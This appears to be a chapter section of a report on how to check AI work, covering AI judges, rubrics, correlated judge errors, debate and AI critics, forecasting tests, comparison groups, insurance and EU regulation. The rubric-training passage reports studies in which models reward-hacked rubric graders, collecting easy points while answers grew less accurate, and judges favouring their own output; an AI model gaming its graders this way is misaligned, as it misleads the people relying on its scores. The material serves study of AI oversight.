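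AI judges are far cheaper than human experts. In *GDPval* (2025), each comparison of two pieces of office work took an expert more than an hour, so 1,000 comparisons at $100 an hour would cost over $100,000. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 comparisons by five current models. The answers being compared were much shorter than GDPval's documents, but length can't account for most of the difference in cost.

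AI judges also agree with experts nearly as often as experts agree with one another. The table includes results from *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), which uses business cases, and *MKA* (2026), which uses professional tasks that an AI agent does from start to finish.

| Test | Measure | AI judge and expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench | Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect | 0.60 | 0.59 |
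| GDPval | Same preference between two pieces of work | 66% | 71% |
| Business disciplines | Scores within 10 percentage points | 40% | 46.7% |
| MKA | Same verdict on a criterion | 96.2% | 99.8% |

Matching the experts is a low standard where experts disagree. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and machines grade legal answers, describes 15 German practice exams, each graded by 15 or 16 people. On an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest grades for the same exam were 6.5 points apart on average.

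A rubric written for the particular task can bring an AI judge's scores much closer to an expert's. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), it raised the correlation between the two from 0.20 to 0.63. But this is partly because the rubric settles in advance what counts, and graders can agree closely on a score that isn't valid. Simple criteria also produce more agreement than subtle ones. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that letting judges give partial credit lowered their agreement with people by about 20 percentage points. Without partial credit, though, a rough demand estimate gets the same score as an excellent one.

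Nagl found no study of whether AI graders give fair credit to a defensible answer that the rubric's author did not expect. Fair credit for such answers may matter more for strategy than for law exams, since the best strategic advice might be something the rubric omits, such as licensing a filter design to a Brazilian manufacturer.

Some well-known biases of AI judges have weakened. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the order of two answers changed up to 37% of verdicts by judges from 2024 but at most 6% by current ones, beyond what chance would explain. An emotional tone or an added citation still sways current judges, although the citations in the test were invented, so a judge might be right to count them against an answer. Judges also favor their own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that this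 bias shifted scores on a medical test by up to 10 points, which could easily change which model ranks first.

### Training against a rubric

Developers also use rubric scores to train models on work that a program can't check, and rubrics fail most clearly in this use. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions with a weak AI judge. The judge gave credit for more criteria as training went on. Three stronger models unanimously rejected 39 percent of the new credits early in training and 65 percent by the end. With a better judge, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

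The better judge solved only part of the problem. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less relevant.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the way rubrics add up points. After training, a small model's score on ordinary medical rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria, written by doctors, for whether the answer got the main decision right for the patient. When a parent wrote that their baby had a fever, the model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both doctors' criteria for that case. It had learned to collect easy points, much as the memo scored 19 without estimating demand.

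The researchers then grouped related criteria and gave an answer a group's points only if it met all of them and avoided a named failure. This raised the second score to 36.8 without lowering the first, but the second score was still far below the untrained model's. An AI judge applied the doctors' criteria, so these scores may contain some of the errors the study is about.

A company that uses a rubric only to compare finished memos puts much less optimization pressure on the rubric than a developer who trains a model with it. But the company usually can't find out whether the developer trained the model on similar rubrics. It could keep its own criteria private and have people read a few of the highest-scoring memos without consulting the criteria.

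### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using a second judge seems like an easy way to catch the first one's errors. If two checkers each miss 20 percent of faults and their misses are independent, both miss only 4 percent. If their misses are correlated, they share more of them:

Faults both miss = 0.2 × 0.2 + correlation × 0.2 × 0.8

With a correlation of 0.6, both miss 13.6 percent. Out of 1,000 faults, the second checker would leave 136 undetected instead of 40.

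A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI choose the better of two answers. The models were right about 92 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, even though the models came from three different companies. Weaker, openly available models made more errors, but their errors were less correlated.

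Adding judges therefore soon stops helping. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

Independent judges = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.56 between judges, three are worth 1.4 independent judges, and no number of them is worth more than 1.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on short language problems. The panel was worth about two independent judges, and its best model alone did about as well as the whole panel or better. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 problems in one set. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models on similar problems and found that they were still worth only about two independent judges.

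Both studies treated the majority view of many people as the right answer, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers to questions that have more than one. Panels also became more varied and very slightly more accurate when Li and colleagues replaced at most two strong judges with weaker ones that made different mistakes.

A person or a different kind of test may be a more useful second check than another model. If a person and an AI each miss 20 percent of faults, but their misses have a correlation of only 0.2, then 7.2 percent of faults get past both. The company could measure the correlation by planting errors in old memos, but only for the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

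### AI help for human reviewers

AI can also look for problems and leave the verdict to a person. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They knew what a reviewer should find because they had people insert bugs into the code. AI critics caught more of these bugs than paid human reviewers. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer problems that didn't exist.

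In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested this with people answering questions about stories they had not read. The debaters had the text and could quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. People were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one.

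The judges could rely on the quotations because the text contained the answer. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with AI models as judges. The judges answered more accurately after a debate than on their own when the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. Two AI systems debating the Brazil memo could expose a wrong import duty or a contradiction, but neither could quote a passage that settles how many filters Brazilians will buy.

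These experiments used much older models. Newer ones should find more errors, but they may also produce more convincing arguments for wrong answers. For work without a known answer, researchers would have to compare assisted reviews with later outcomes, and few have done so. Nagl notes that nobody has tested whether law examiners correct an AI's grade when it is wrong but stated confidently.

AI checkers do better when they inspect the work itself instead of reading a description of it. In Lin, Chen and colleagues' (2026) *Verify by Doing*, one AI system did office tasks while another opened the files to check what had changed. Both improved their methods as they went, without seeing the true scores. The pair succeeded on 37.0 percent of 600 tasks, compared with 31.2 percent when an AI chose the best of six attempts and 42.6 percent when a system could see the true scores. The researchers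 warn that the two systems may share errors and that the checker may miss delayed effects. The second problem would apply to entering Brazil, because nearly all the consequences are delayed.

### Forecasts with known outcomes

Forecasting competitions test judgment on questions that nobody can answer yet. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower average scores are better.

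In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, its continuing test of AI forecasters. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier competitions, scored 0.081, and the best AI model scored 0.101 (lower scores are better). The institute projected from the trend that AI models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from late 2025 to early 2028. An AI system from the startup Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition mostly for people.

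These results are good evidence that AI can make useful judgments under uncertainty, and the outcomes don't depend on a grader's taste. But someone else had already chosen the questions and defined them precisely, and most resolved within months.

The company could ask its AI a few hundred shorter-term questions about Brazil, such as whether the import duty will change by June or whether a competitor will raise its prices. If the difference between two forecasters' scores on the same question has a standard deviation of 0.15, detecting an average difference of 0.02 takes about 440 questions. Within a year, the directors would have a fair idea of how well the AI forecasts events in that market, but they still wouldn't know whether it can choose a country.

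### Keeping a comparison group

An organization can introduce AI in stages and keep using the old process for a random sample of decisions. The Swedish breast-screening trial used the old process for half of the women. A company can use it for a much smaller share of its decisions.

Suppose the water-filter company uses AI to answer 10,000 customer emails a week and saves $2 on each. It leaves 1,000 a week to its staff. If staff solve the customer's problem 90 percent of the time and the AI 88 percent, the company needs about 2,000 emails in the staff group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Collecting them takes two weeks and costs $4,000 in lost savings. A permanent staff group would also keep people in practice and let the company test each new model.

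This suits decisions that are frequent, similar and quick to show results, such as answering customers, setting prices, forecasting stock and reviewing small loans. It works less well if the AI's effects spread between the groups, for example if staff start copying the AI's replies. It hardly helps with the 20 strategic decisions the company makes each year.

### Work that is easier to check

Sometimes changing what the AI produces takes less work than improving the checker. *"It's Hard to Eval" Is a Product Smell* (Husain, 2026) describes three products whose only output was a finished answer, and how to redesign them.

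One product wrote medical reports of fifty pages or more for injury claims. To verify a report, a doctor had to read the whole patient file, which could take as long as writing the report. In Husain's redesign, the AI first lists important facts, contradictions and missing evidence, each with a link to the page it came from. The doctor accepts or rejects each one, and the AI builds the report from those decisions. A second product, which used to write lesson plans from scratch, now starts from a plan that schools already use and shows the teacher the two things it changed. A third, which answers questions about company data, now shows its calculations and lists what it couldn't verify.

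A Brazil memo designed this way would link the import duty to the official schedule, show the calculation behind the $400 million market figure, and state that the third-year sales figure depends on a guess about price. The directors could check the duty in a minute and spend the rest of the meeting discussing the guess.

Husain's examples are design sketches, with no measurements of how many more errors people caught. Showing reasons can even make reviewers less careful. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Links to sources should be safer than explanations, but only if people open them.

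### What each method can remove

The table starts with the difficulties that these methods reduce most.

| Difficulty | What helps most | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Checking takes too much work | Rubrics with AI judges, and outputs that show their sources | Anything important that the criteria leave out |
| Reviewers miss errors | AI critics and checkers that inspect the work | Errors that the AI and the reviewer both miss |
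| Luck hides the quality of decisions | A random comparison group, or many scored forecasts | Decisions too rare to average |
| Nobody sees the option not taken | A random comparison group | The answer for any single decision |
| Results take years | Short-term forecasts, as a proxy | The wait for the outcome itself |
| Experts share a mistaken belief | Nothing until outcomes contradict it | Most of the problem |
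| People want different things | Nothing | All of it |
| A direct test would be dangerous | Nothing that replaces the test | Reliance on proxies |

The last three difficulties have little to do with how much checking costs. AI judges trained on what experts believe would share the experts' mistakes, however little they cost to run, and they can't choose the directors' goal.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in robotics. It reviewed about 150 ways of judging what a robot does, from human observers to signals inside the robot's own model. As judgments required fewer resources and came earlier and more often, a high score became weaker evidence that the robot had done its task. In robotics, a person can at least check the result by looking, for example to see whether the robot put a cup on the table.

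### Who will pay

Even when a checking method is cheap, someone still has to write the rubrics, keep the comparison groups and collect the outcomes. Carlsmith expects companies to do this because they want to automate more work. A company has less reason to pay for checking when others bear the losses, but insurers, courts and regulators can give it more reason to.

Some insurers have started by declining to cover AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional advice. A company that loses this cover has to bear its own AI losses, which gives it a reason to check the AI's work.

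Other insurers sell new cover for AI. In 2025, the startup Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that can pay out when an AI system performs much worse than it did when they first assessed it. Such a policy can cover a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95 percent to 85, but not strategy advice whose accuracy nobody has measured.

Where the chance of failure can be measured, insurance creates a reason to pay for measuring it. If a failure costs $1 million and its yearly chance is somewhere between 1 and 10 percent, a fair annual premium is between $10,000 and $100,000, so a good evaluation could save a careful customer tens of thousands of dollars. But insurers also depend on customers failing at different times. With 1,000 customers and a 1 percent chance of failure each, an insurer expects about 10 claims a year. If all of them use the same model, one fault could produce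 1,000 claims at once.

Courts and customers have mostly punished errors that were easy to check, including two that anyone could have found in a few minutes. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to repay the Australian government part of its fee for a report that contained invented references.

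The EU's new product liability rules cover software, including AI, sold from December 9, 2026. People can claim without proving that the maker was careless, but only for harms such as injury, damaged property or lost data, and the rules wouldn't help a company that lost money in Brazil.

The EU's AI Act goes further. It will require providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyze data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime, and organizations that use the systems to monitor them and keep logs. Nobody had that duty for mammography software in the United States. But the EU has postponed these rules to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and grading exams, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

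European data protection law already restricts some delegation to AI. Nagl explains that the EU's highest court treats a score as an automated decision if someone else's decision draws strongly on it. An examiner who simply accepts an AI's grade may therefore be breaking the law, even if the examiner signs it. How much review is enough remains unsettled.

Strategy advice is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so even after August 2028, no regulator will require the water-filter company to compare its Brazil memo with its accounts.
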